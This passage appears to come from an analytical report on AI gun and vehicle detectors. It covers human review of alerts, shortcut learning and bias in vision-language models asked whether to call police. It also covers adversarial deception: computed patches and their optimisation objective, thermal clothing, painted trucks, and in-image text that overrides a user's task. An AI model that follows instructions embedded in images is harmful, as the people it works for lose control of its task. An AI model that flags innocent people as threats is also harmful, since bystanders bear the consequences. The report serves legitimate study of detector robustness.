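Vendors who make the filter argument concede a good deal to the critics. Omnilert writes that computers have blind spots about human behaviour and intent, which is why a person verifies each detection, and it calls its product a decision-support tool. ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* (2025) states that "AI alone shouldn't make life-critical calls." ZeroEyes, like Omnilert, gives detection priority over avoiding false alarms, and it relies on its own analysts to remove them.

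On this view, low precision means paying guards to check false alerts. At the imaginary site, only about one alert in 1,050 was real. That rate would be hopeless as a basis for calling the police, but it is quite good for choosing ten pictures a day for a guard to look at, since nobody could watch all 10,000 entries with the same care. Joint Base Charleston reported that a ZeroEyes executive made this point at an American air base, where he compared watching many camera feeds for threats to looking for a needle in a haystack.

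The benefit is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the software's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, as before. If reviewers confirm a share *r* of the real alerts and wrongly confirm a share *s* of the false ones, the whole system has

detection rate = *dr*, false-alarm rate = *fs*.

Suppose the guard confirms 98% of real alerts and 1% of false ones. False alarms then drop from ten a day to one every ten days, and about one confirmed alert in 12 is real. The detection rate falls from 95% to 93%. The operator could lower the detector's threshold to catch more weapons and have the guard screen the extra alerts.

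The main objection follows from the same formula. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, human review never recovers a weapon that the software missed. ZeroEyes says that it does not detect concealed or holstered guns. Reviewing alerts doesn't help against hiding, or against disguise if the harmless label triggers no alert. The values of *r* and *s* used here are also invented, and real reviewers may do worse when they are tired or the picture is ambiguous. The claim on ZeroEyes's website that human verification "minimizes false positives" is believable, but the promise of "zero false positives" in another version of the company's text is not.

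School districts that use these products make the same argument. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that Omnilert's alerts concern objects, not individuals, and that trained safety staff validate or cancel each one before anyone notifies the police. The district issued the statement after police responded to an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. According to the Baltimore Sun (2025), Omnilert called the alert a false positive but maintained that the system had responded as designed. SecurityInformed's *ZeroEyes* reports that the security director of Kanawha County Schools in West Virginia valued ZeroEyes's analysts because a neighbouring district, using another company's detector, had received so many false alarms that staff ignored them.

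Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, argues that these weaknesses are manageable in weapons. It gives grants only to developers who comply with rules on the ethical use of AI. The defence ministry leaves the final decision to a human and says that the autonomy it permits depends on how serious a mistake would be. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* described human control as a safety measure more than an ethical one. Software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and although nobody died, the mistake persuaded those involved that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

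The human check on a drone's target comes early, though. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes tests in which each drone had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) recorded in September that six of seven manufacturers passed. A pilot who approves a strike at that distance judges a small image, and may be unable to correct the choice when the drone gets close enough to show more. It is also disputed whether a person always approves the strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a report in August, contested by Ukraine, that fully autonomous systems were already entering combat there.

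### The facts in dispute

Few defenders claim that a picture reveals intent, and critics have no reason to deny that engineers can reduce recognition errors. Most of what still divides them is a matter of fact:

1. **Which cues do detectors use?** Better data will help most if detectors learn the features of the weapon itself. If they learn backgrounds, postures or other superficial cues, good scores in one place may mean little in another.
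2. **How well does deliberate deception work in the field?** The RAND trials suggest that computed patterns fail at a distance, but they leave open how detectors cope with decoys, disguise and plain camouflage, and how much these cost the deceiver.
3. **What happens in service?** Defenders need low rates of missed weapons and a manageable number of false alarms at real schools, stadiums and front lines, where misses are harder to count.
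4. **Do more signals help?** Another sensor is useful against an opponent only if the opponent cannot cheaply copy what it measures, and if the software combines the sensors better than Uber's did.
5. **Do people catch the mistakes?** The filter argument needs reviewers who stay alert after hundreds of false alarms, have enough time and information to disagree with the software, and work with colleagues who act on their verdict.

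## Which visual cues detectors rely on

Training rewards a network only for matching human labels, so it favours any feature that helps predict them, whether that is the barrel of a gun or the carpet in the room where the guns were photographed. Because training has no information about why a feature goes with a label, it does not distinguish coincidences from causes. Researchers call the resulting reliance on superficial cues shortcut learning.

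### A detector with two cues

Suppose a detector uses only two cues, the shape of a gun and the posture of a hand gripping one, and half of its training pictures show a gun. The gun shape appears in 90% of the gun pictures and 10% of the others, and the posture appears in 95% of the gun pictures and 5% of the others. Suppose also that the cues are independent among pictures with the same label.

The detector now receives a picture with the posture but no gun shape. The posture is 19 times as common in gun pictures as in harmless ones (0.95/0.05), while a missing gun shape is 9 times as common in harmless pictures (0.90/0.10). With equal priors, the odds are

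gun : harmless = (0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) = 19 : 9,

which gives a probability of 19/28, or about 68%, that the picture shows a gun. In the opposite case, a gun shape without the posture, the probability is 9/28, or about 32%.

At a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags an empty hand in the right position and misses a real gun in an unusual grip. When posture and gun shape disagree, it always follows posture, so it would still be right 95% of the time if it ignored gun shape altogether. The detector learned to do this because following posture is the most accurate rule for these pictures. A threshold of 0.7 would require both cues, which would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of harmless pictures but raise misses from 5% to 14.5% of guns.

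The detector's score becomes misleading when the setting changes. If 30% of harmless people in a new building hold their phones in the same posture, the detector will still score the posture alone at 68%. The true probability there would be about 26% if guns were as common as in training, and close to zero if they were rare. Real networks use far more than two features, which are seldom independent, so the example shows only how a shortcut can arise from correct training.

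The best-known story about shortcuts is probably a legend. In it, an army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs. The network does well in tests, but it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographer took the tank pictures under cloud and the others in sunshine. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which disagree on the details, and found no original study. Branwen suspects the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about early research in the 1960s.

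In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked an image generator to make people in photographs look criminal or innocent, then found that the two sets could be separated with about 97% accuracy. When they looked at the pictures, they saw that the generator had added mugshot backgrounds, police placards and text to the "criminal" ones. Those props could explain the accuracy even if the faces didn't differ, so the researchers rewrote the request to forbid them.

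### Texture, written words and near-blank images

Researchers can find out which cue a network follows by showing it pictures in which two cues conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used pictures such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two animals, they followed the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22% of the time. That figure rose to 81% after the team retrained the network on pictures with randomly altered textures, which suggests that much of its reliance on texture came from the training pictures. This reliance matters for detecting military targets because paint changes a truck's surface without changing its shape.

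Written words can also override an object's appearance. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI tested CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with phrases. It recognised an apple with a probability of about 86%, but when they attached a paper label reading "iPod", it classified the apple as an iPod with a probability of more than 99%. This shortcut is natural for a network trained on captioned pictures, because the writing in them often does name the object.

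The weakness for written words has persisted since both experiments. It affects vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and can answer questions about a scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM that tested 99 such models on pictures with misleading words. Accuracy fell by an average of 26%, and handwritten words had much the same effect as words added digitally. *QuISE* (2026) describes further experiments in which text inside a picture acted as an instruction and replaced the user's task.

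A conventional gun detector has probably not learned to connect written words with objects, so a misleading word is less likely to affect it. The risk would grow if a security company used a vision-language model to describe scenes or check alerts.

Some networks give confident labels to images that contain almost nothing. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image and let a program alter random pixels, keeping each change that made a classifier more confident in a chosen label. They did this for 1,000 labels and three networks trained on everyday photographs. After 50,000 attempts per label, the program had altered between 1% and 4% of the pixels, and no person could have recognised an object. The networks' median confidence in the chosen labels was between 97% and 99.6%.

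Such images are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the images in the training set. These networks divide 100% confidence among their labels and have no "none of these" option. This explains why a near-blank image gets a label at all, but not why the confidence in that label is so close to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks with fooling images as an extra category. When they allowed the program three times as many attempts, median confidence again reached at least 97% for all three networks. Retraining did protect one network, ResNet-50, against an older method of making such images, reducing its median confidence from about 80% to 3%.

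The experiment is weak evidence about security cameras because it used general classifiers, whereas object detectors also learn to leave the background unlabelled, and because the program had to read the network's confidence thousands of times. It does show that a network can give a label a near-certain score when the image contains no recognisable object.

### Guns on unfamiliar cameras

Yellapragada and colleagues found that handgun detectors trained on staged scenes do very badly on real robbery footage. Poor image quality accounts for part of this. The same detectors scored only 16 to 64 out of 100 for finding people in the robbery footage, compared with 87 to 89 for detectors trained on it.

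The team's other two tests separate image quality from what the detectors had learned about guns. Each test used a collection of staged footage and compared detectors trained on that collection with detectors trained on the other two collections.

| Test footage | Object | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear staged scenes | Handguns | 87–92 | 48–61 |
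| Clear staged scenes | People | 94–97 | 90–96 |
| Mock attack | Handguns | 37–49 | 16–27 |
| Mock attack | People | 80–86 | 83–88 |

On unfamiliar footage, the detectors found people about as well as before, but their handgun scores fell by roughly a third to a half. So the new scenes were clear enough, but what the detectors had learned about handguns did not carry over well. This does not prove that they relied on backgrounds or postures, because all of them started from networks already trained to find people in a large general collection of photographs, and they had far fewer examples of handguns.

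Another result suggests that training on staged footage can lower detectors' scores. The team trained five detectors on the staged collections first and then on the real robbery footage. Four scored 4 to 11 points lower than the same designs without the staged training, and the fifth scored the same. The team thought the staged collections might have been too small to help, but that alone would not explain the lower scores.

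Labels also affect what a detector learns to flag. Yellapragada and colleagues counted shotguns and assault rifles in the mock attack as background because the benchmark covers only handguns. Training therefore penalised a detector for flagging a rifle, which a buyer would not expect if the product description said only "gun".

### What posture adds

Handguns look small on security cameras and hands often cover them, so several teams have tried to use the rest of the body. The system in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) locates a person's joints, then uses them to find the hands and draw a stick figure of the body. One part of the network processes the image of the hand and another processes the stick figure. The system combines the results to classify whether the hand holds a gun.

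The team compared this system with a version that examined only the hands. Their published rates imply the following counts:

| Test images | Version | Handguns found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos (297 handguns) | Hands only | 219 | 6 |
| YouTube videos (297 handguns) | Hands and posture | 249 | 22 |
| Unfamiliar camera footage (300 handguns) | Hands only | 61 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar camera footage (300 handguns) | Hands and posture | 101 | 11 |

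Posture helped most when the gun was hard to see. In one picture the gun was almost completely hidden and in another it was blurred, but both people stood in a clear shooting stance. Using posture also increased false detections. In one case, the system applied the label "handgun" because of a person's posture and an object in their right hand, although the version that looked only at hands had classified the same picture correctly. Even with posture, the system missed two-thirds of the guns in the unfamiliar footage.

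The training pictures came from clips of a man holding a gun in shooting poses, a shooter video game, and videos of shooting practice, so guns and shooting stances nearly always appeared together. The test sets had about one handgun per image, so they are a poor measure of false alarms in a corridor where nobody is armed. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues expected phones, keys and wallets to be an important source of errors.

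Posture can also remove a false alarm. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) show a student whose book is labelled as a gun when the system lacks posture data, but not when it has them. Their basic detector had also mistaken an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns. The final system scored 98 out of 100 on a lenient measure of accuracy. However, the book is a single example, and the study can't show how much posture helped overall because the team also added 9,000 training images. Only 50 of the 9,500 images in the full collection came from its set of harmless scenes.

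The same system prints "Threat Detected!" whenever a hand is close enough to a gun, even if the hand is a police officer's.

Posture is a better cue than a carpet, because aiming a gun requires a certain grip and stance. But people hold other things in similar ways, and a student's hand position apparently contributed to the Baltimore County alert. A person carrying a gun at their side may also not show the posture at all. Developers could measure the problem with pictures in which the cues conflict, as Geirhos and colleagues did for texture and shape. They would need many pictures of harmless objects held like guns and of guns held in unusual ways. Neither of the posture studies included such a test.

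### Skin tone, clothing and surroundings

Unlike a detector limited to a fixed list of objects, a vision-language model can label a person suspicious when prompted. Several studies have measured whether the person's appearance or surroundings change the model's answer.

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 real videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. Human annotators recorded what each person was doing, their skin tone and whether it was night. The researchers then asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet whether someone should call the police. When the video showed no crime, GPT-4 still answered "yes" in 12% of cases, Gemini in 39% and Claude in 43%.

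After allowing for activity and other recorded factors, darker skin did not make any of the three models more likely to recommend calling the police. It made Gemini about 6 percentage points less likely to do so, partly because Gemini gave more noncommittal answers about people with dark skin. Surroundings had larger effects. Night-time raised the chance of a recommendation to call the police by 33 to 48 points. GPT-4 and Gemini were also less likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although they were not given the camera locations. The estimated difference between a neighbourhood with no white residents and one with only white residents was 31 points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini.

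Jain and colleagues did not control for clothing, facial expressions or most objects in the scene, so it is unknown which visual differences between neighbourhoods affected the models' answers. Clothing may have had an effect, since high-visibility vests came up more often in GPT-4's responses for mostly white neighbourhoods, and dark clothing came up more often in Claude's responses for the others. The GPT-4 estimates are the least reliable because it refused to answer about four times in five.

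In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) generated matching pictures of Black and white men and women to keep clothing and background nearly constant. Ten scenes were ambiguous, such as a person in a ski mask who might be a skier or a robber. They asked four models to choose between the innocent and the criminal reading and found no significant racial difference, although each model gave only 60 answers per racial group.

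Differences appeared when the models wrote freely. One model described a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask, which in a threat detector would be a false alarm linked to race. Another model, however, treated only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. When all four people wore the same orange prison jumpsuit, every model associated the Black man with crime and none associated the white woman with it, so the effect of the clothing depended on who wore it.

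*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight recent models on 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. Nine questions concerned law and security, including whether the person probably posed a security threat. A face doesn't provide enough information to answer that, so the expected answer to eight of the nine was "cannot tell". GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 86% of the time on these questions, and Llama 3.2 Vision only 7%.

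A model that answers "no threat" also fails the test, so these figures are not rates of false accusation. The rate of adverse answers, such as "suspect" or "criminal", differed between racial groups by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues note that when adverse answers are rare, even a small gap can mean one group receives them several times as often as another. They did not report significance tests. Their main finding is that models often judge people from a face when they should decline, which a model can do equally to every group.

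For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 workplace photographs and left the clothes and background unchanged. They asked models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two versions the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose women, but their rankings of racial groups varied. This method isolates the effect of the face better than those of the other studies. But comfort is a looser idea than threat, and the models had to choose one person even if neither looked dangerous.

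Other studies find bias without measuring threat judgements:

- Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, found that models gave degrading animal labels to people with dark skin four to seven times as often as to people with light skin.
- Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VisBias*, examined guesses about income, education, politics and religion.
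- *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) is closer to the subject, since models called the same street scenes unsafe more often when the prompt mentioned a Black or Native American identity. The researchers changed the words in the prompt, however, and not the people in the picture.

These results are a reason to test security products for similar effects, but they do not show how often a camera would raise a false alarm about a person.

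### Newer and larger models

Newer models rely less on texture. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that their largest network classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. The human figure is not much higher than 87%.

Other cues show no such trend. Of the three networks in the SPOOF experiments, the newest was the easiest to fool. Hazirbas and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP were more confident in their degrading labels, and that a newer model that scored better on standard tests had a wider gap between skin tones. In tests by Khazaie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer to 83% of the questions on law and security, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, to only 46%. GPT-5.2 did best on those questions and had the lowest rate of biased free-text answers,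 so a recent model can do well. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

The two-cue example suggests why a larger network is not enough on its own. If posture predicts the label better than gun shape in the training pictures, training favors posture in a large network just as it does in a small one. More varied pictures can break the link between a cue and the label, as the altered textures did for ResNet-50. A large model trained on many kinds of scene may therefore rely less on some shortcuts, but will keep those that hold throughout its training data.

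Results for gun detection are similarly mixed. The two newest networks that Yellapragada and colleagues tested scored highest on real robbery footage after training on it, at about 57 out of 100. After training only on staged scenes, they scored about 7 and 8 on real robbery footage, below two of the older designs, though they did best when the unfamiliar footage was the mock attack. Many gun detectors also have to run on small processors in or near the camera, so they cannot simply adopt the largest models.

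## How well deliberate deception works in the field

If a detector relies on texture, posture or the usual colour of an army truck, an opponent can change those features. An opponent with technical skill can use the detector's network to compute a pattern designed to fool it, and others can use paint, old tyres or a cardboard box. Researchers have measured the effect of computed patterns in some detail, but the methods photographed in war are the simple ones, and there is very little data on how well those work.

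### The first patch that hid a person

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé described a printed pattern that made a YOLO detector miss the person carrying it. Patches that worked inside image files already existed, but this one attracted attention because it worked on paper, in front of a camera. One of the image-file patches, by Liu and colleagues, cut a YOLO detector's score from 65.7 to 0.02 out of 100, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023).

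Thys and colleagues demonstrated the printed patch without measuring how often it worked. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, later tested it digitally on photographs of people. The patch reduced the score of YOLOv2, the version it was designed to fool, from 100 to 25. A patch of random coloured pixels reduced the score only to 92, so the effect came mostly from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

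### How a patch is computed

A program computes a patch by adjusting its colours while the detector's weights stay fixed, the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights and leaves the pictures unchanged. The program starts with random colours, pastes the patch into many photographs of the object and runs the detector on them. It then calculates how a small change in each pixel of the patch would affect the detector's scores, changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the scores, and repeats the process.

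Let *P* be the patch, *x* a photograph and *t* a random change in viewing conditions, such as a different angle, distance or brightness. Let *s*(*x*, *t*, *P*) be the highest score that the detector gives to any box in the altered photograph. The program looks for the patch that minimises

average of *s*(*x*, *t*, *P*) + *a* · *R*(*P*) + *b* · *N*(*P*),

where the average covers all the photographs and random changes. *R* measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, *N* measures how far the colours are from those a printer can reproduce, and *a* and *b* set how much these two penalties count.

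Without the average, the program could find a pattern that works in one photograph and fails as soon as the camera moves. The smoothness penalty matters because a distant camera blends neighbouring colours, which destroys fine detail, but too much smoothness also weakens a patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that a patch computed without the penalty cut a detector's scores by 33% on average, compared with 81% for a moderate penalty and 47% for a very heavy one.

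Even if a patch keeps the detector's average score low, the score may still be high from some angles. The wearer usually cannot choose where the camera is, and a single good view may be enough to raise an alert.

### Why a patch may fail on another detector

The calculation depends on the exact weights of one network. Two networks can agree on almost every ordinary photograph and still respond to different details, and the program exploits the details that the first network responds to. Bagley and colleagues measured how much less effective patches made for YOLOv2 are against other detectors by pasting them into photographs given to those detectors. In the table, 100 is each detector's output on the unaltered photographs.

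| Detector | Random pattern | 2019 patch | Best of two newer patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to make the patches) | 92 | 25 | 16 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 92 | 35 | 27 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 69 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 | 49 |

The patches worked well against a small relative of YOLOv2 but had little effect on the largest YOLOv5 model, where the 2019 patch reduced performance by only about 8 points more than random pixels did. An attacker who does not know which detector a building uses therefore cannot rely on a patch made for a different one.

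Bagley and colleagues also tested patches in front of a real camera. To keep the light and position constant, they showed each patch on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people, 2 to 9 metres away. The patches lowered YOLOv2's scores, but the effect was erratic and generally shrank with distance. When real people moved and turned, the patches failed in most positions. The team also tried the patches on camera with unfamiliar detectors, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". YOLOv2 is about ten years old, so even the successes are weak evidence about current products.

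### Cars photographed from above

Woo and Lee compared digital and printed patches on cars seen from overhead. They used YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. One design altered the car's appearance, and another altered only its surroundings.

In the digital test, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on unaltered pictures and between 4 and 11 on pictures with computed patches. Random patterns of the same size and shape lowered the score to between 20 and 40. For the design that altered the car, the computed patch lowered the score by 50 points and the random pattern lowered it by 36. The detector evidently had trouble finding an unfamiliar-looking car even when the pattern on it hadn't been computed to fool it.

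The tests with printed patches used three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. The measure was the detector's average score with the patch divided by its average score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Setting | Design | Share of the score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | Altered the car | 20–34% |
| Side street | Altered the surroundings | 43% and 75% |
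| Car park | Altered the car | 21%, 51% and 75% |

The design that altered the surroundings lowered scores the most in the digital test but was the weaker of the two outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that it depends on precise alignment between the car and the background, which small changes in viewpoint disturb. This is a good reason to distrust claims based only on edited images.

The paper's abstract gives only the strongest of these outdoor figures, 20–34%. A patch hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the detection threshold. If a detector normally gives a car 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a patch that leaves 25% of the score hides the car, but one that leaves 75% does not. The outdoor results do not show how often the cars' scores fell below a threshold, or how well a printed random pattern would have worked. The results may also be older than they appear, because Woo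 and Lee credit the table to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues.

Even so, the patches had some effect from heights of 40 to 60 metres, while those in RAND's desert trials stopped working above roughly 30 metres. The two teams used different patterns, cameras and detectors, so neither result sets a general height limit.

Woo and Lee also concluded that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing a patch does not make it stronger, though their figures are mixed. Patches computed with simulated weather lowered the detector's confidence less, but they left its overall accuracy at 4 to 6 out of 100, compared with 6 to 11 for patches computed without it.

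### Thermal cameras

The strongest recent results for hiding people come from thermal imaging, which records heat instead of visible light. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but shows a computed pattern to a thermal camera. The researchers tested it on YOLOv9, a 2024 detector that they had trained on thermal street scenes and whose workings they knew fully. Volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, wearing one of three kinds of clothing.

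| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Random pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Computed pattern | 80% | 77% |

Zhu and colleagues' experiment is better than most because they used a fairly recent detector, filmed people from all sides and included a random pattern for comparison. The effect fell quickly beyond 8 metres, and crossing the arms reduced it by about 20 percentage points. They counted a person as missed if no matching box scored at least 0.7, so the detector would miss fewer people with a lower threshold.

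The clothing transferred to other detectors better than the patches Bagley and colleagues tested. Six other detectors missed the wearer in 19% to 50% of images when the pattern was computed against YOLOv9 alone, and in 57% to 68% when it was computed against several detectors at once. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore protects it less than the YOLOv2 results suggest.

A change of camera type can hinder an attacker more than a change of detector. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf studied this using films of military and civilian vehicles in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They laid a nearly invisible pattern over the whole video frame, which an attacker could do only by breaking into the camera or its data feed. A pattern computed for thermal images of vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced a YOLOv3 detector's score by 89% on average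 at other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. A pattern computed for visible light reduced the score on thermal video by only 7% in the daytime and 2% at night.

In the same study, the detector performed much worse at long range even without an attack. On unaltered thermal video, it scored 86 out of 100 at 1,000 metres and 10 at 4,500 metres.

### Errors that have to last

Most of these experiments score each image separately, but a security camera records many frames of the same person. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector that missed a person in 80% of frames would have only an 11% chance of missing them ten times in a row. Successive frames are so similar that their errors are not independent, so the real chance is between 11% and 80%.

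Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey from April, argue that this is the main weakness of the research. Surveillance systems often follow a person over time and may combine visible and thermal cameras, so an error has to last across frames and sensors to matter. The survey sets out five stages of testing:

1. digital tests on a single detector;
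2. printed or wearable patterns at short range;
3. changes of distance and camera;
4. success over many frames against software that tracks people;
5. combined visible and thermal cameras, and patterns that the wearer can switch on.

Most papers cover only the early stages. The studies by Bagley, Woo and Zhu and their colleagues all partly cover the third stage, but none reports success against a tracker. Dela Cruz and colleagues made no measurements, but they list newer work on the later stages, including a printed patch against tracking software in 2024 and switchable clothing for both kinds of camera in 2026.

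How long an error must last depends on the rule for raising an alert. If the software needs several detections before raising an alert, as the system of Qi and colleagues does, a pattern could succeed without working in every frame.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes the best-known case of deception without computation in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for the Pentagon's research agency spent several days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground and two approached under a cardboard box.

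The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, so the detector made a recognition error. It had probably learned what people look like when they walk, although nobody seems to have checked this by retraining it. A single picture of a box does not show whether anyone is underneath, which is an information gap, but a video of a box crossing a field strongly suggests that someone is. A person would notice the movement at once, but a detector that examines each frame for human shapes does not use it.

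The Marines' eight successes in eight attempts come from a story that an official told Scharre, not from a published trial. The account omits the detector's design, its threshold and how reliably it detected Marines who walked normally. It shows that a detector can fail badly against people who have had a few days to watch how it learns, but not how often a current product would fail.

### Tyres on bombers

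Photographs from August 2023 show Russian bombers parked with old tyres on their wings and fuselages. The practice is well documented, but journalists at first had to guess its purpose. They thought the tyres might confuse missiles and drones that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described tyres on wings as a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes aircraft hard for many vision models to identify. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some software, but it includes no error rate and does not show that tyres caused any Ukrainian weapon to miss an aircraft.

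### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared online showing Russian army trucks with white stripes over dark green paint. Some trucks had straight zebra stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The idea resembles that of the "dazzle" paint the British navy introduced in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

One Russian blogger described the zebra paint on Russian trucks as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The timing fits that explanation, since Ukraine was using drones with automated targeting, including the American-made Hornet, against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

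Whether the paint works is disputed, and neither side has published figures:

- A pro-war Russian channel thought the stripes unlikely to affect current drone software, as Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reported. A Russian source has little reason to play down a Russian countermeasure, so its doubts deserve some weight.
- Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not prevent strikes at all, in United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A commander would probably say this in either case.
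- Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. Humphreys reasoned that striped trucks are out of distribution for the detector.

In Woo and Lee's digital test, random patterns greatly reduced an old detector's score, which makes Humphreys's view plausible. However, the test did not involve painted trucks, and Ukrainian detectors have been trained on far more varied pictures of military vehicles.

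The effect of paint also depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank quoted in the France 24 article. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* describes a drone with two daytime cameras, which paint could affect, but also mentions Russian reports that Ukraine was testing a thermal camera. Newdick notes that stripes may be much less of a problem for infrared sensors. A thermal camera records the heat of the engine and body, which ordinary paint may change very little.

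### Why the stripes stand out to people

Finding a truck involves noticing that something is there and recognising what it is. High contrast with the background makes an object easier to notice, while stripes that cut across its outline can make it harder to recognise. A drone operator who notices a zebra-striped object on a road can easily work out that it is a truck. An automated detector has no separate step for flagging unusual objects, so if the stripes disrupt the features it learned to associate with trucks, its confidence score falls and it draws no box.

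*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, by Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), compares people with detection software. Volunteers searched for a person in camouflage clothing in pictures of countryside and city, and a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, processed the same scenes. Overall, the detector gave low scores to the people that volunteers found hard to spot. The results differed at close range, where high-contrast, shape-breaking parts of the clothing had a particularly strong effect on the detector. The study used still images of people, so it supports the explanation for trucks but doesn't prove it.

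Paint that helps against software can make matters worse against a human operator. Newdick concludes that it is useful only where no person is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike, but the stripes can still help. RFE/RL describes the Hornet as letting an operator choose an object that the software may already have flagged, which could allow one person to supervise several drones. If the software does not flag a striped truck, the operator may never look at that part of the video.

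### Repainting and retraining

Developers can respond to a new paint scheme by adding pictures of it to the training data. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. The swirling pattern may have been a first step toward such changes. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting, but gave no details.

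The protection from repainting depends on how often the vehicles are repainted and how quickly the detector is retrained. Suppose each new pattern works until a retrained detector is delivered and fails afterwards. If delivery takes time *L* from the pattern's first appearance and the time between repaints is *C*, the paint works for a fraction *L*/*C* of the time, or all of the time if *C* is no longer than *L*. If *L* is three weeks, a fleet of trucks repainted every twelve weeks would be protected a quarter of the time. Continuous protection would require repainting every truck about 17 times a year.

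RAND estimates that a fix takes days to weeks, so three weeks seems realistic once somebody has noticed the problem. The problem should be easy to notice here, because the stripes are conspicuous and Russian bloggers post pictures of them. An opponent could, by contrast, keep a computed patch secret until it was needed.

Retraining can even make the paint a liability. Newdick points out that developers could teach a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. But the Russians could then exploit this superficial cue by painting stripes on a wreck.

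A better solution would be a detector unaffected by paint. Developers could adapt the altered-texture training of Geirhos and colleagues, using computer-generated trucks in thousands of colour schemes, so that they would not have to retrain the detector for each new pattern. Moore warned, however, that programmers might spend a lot of time on such problems and gain little once the next pattern arrived.

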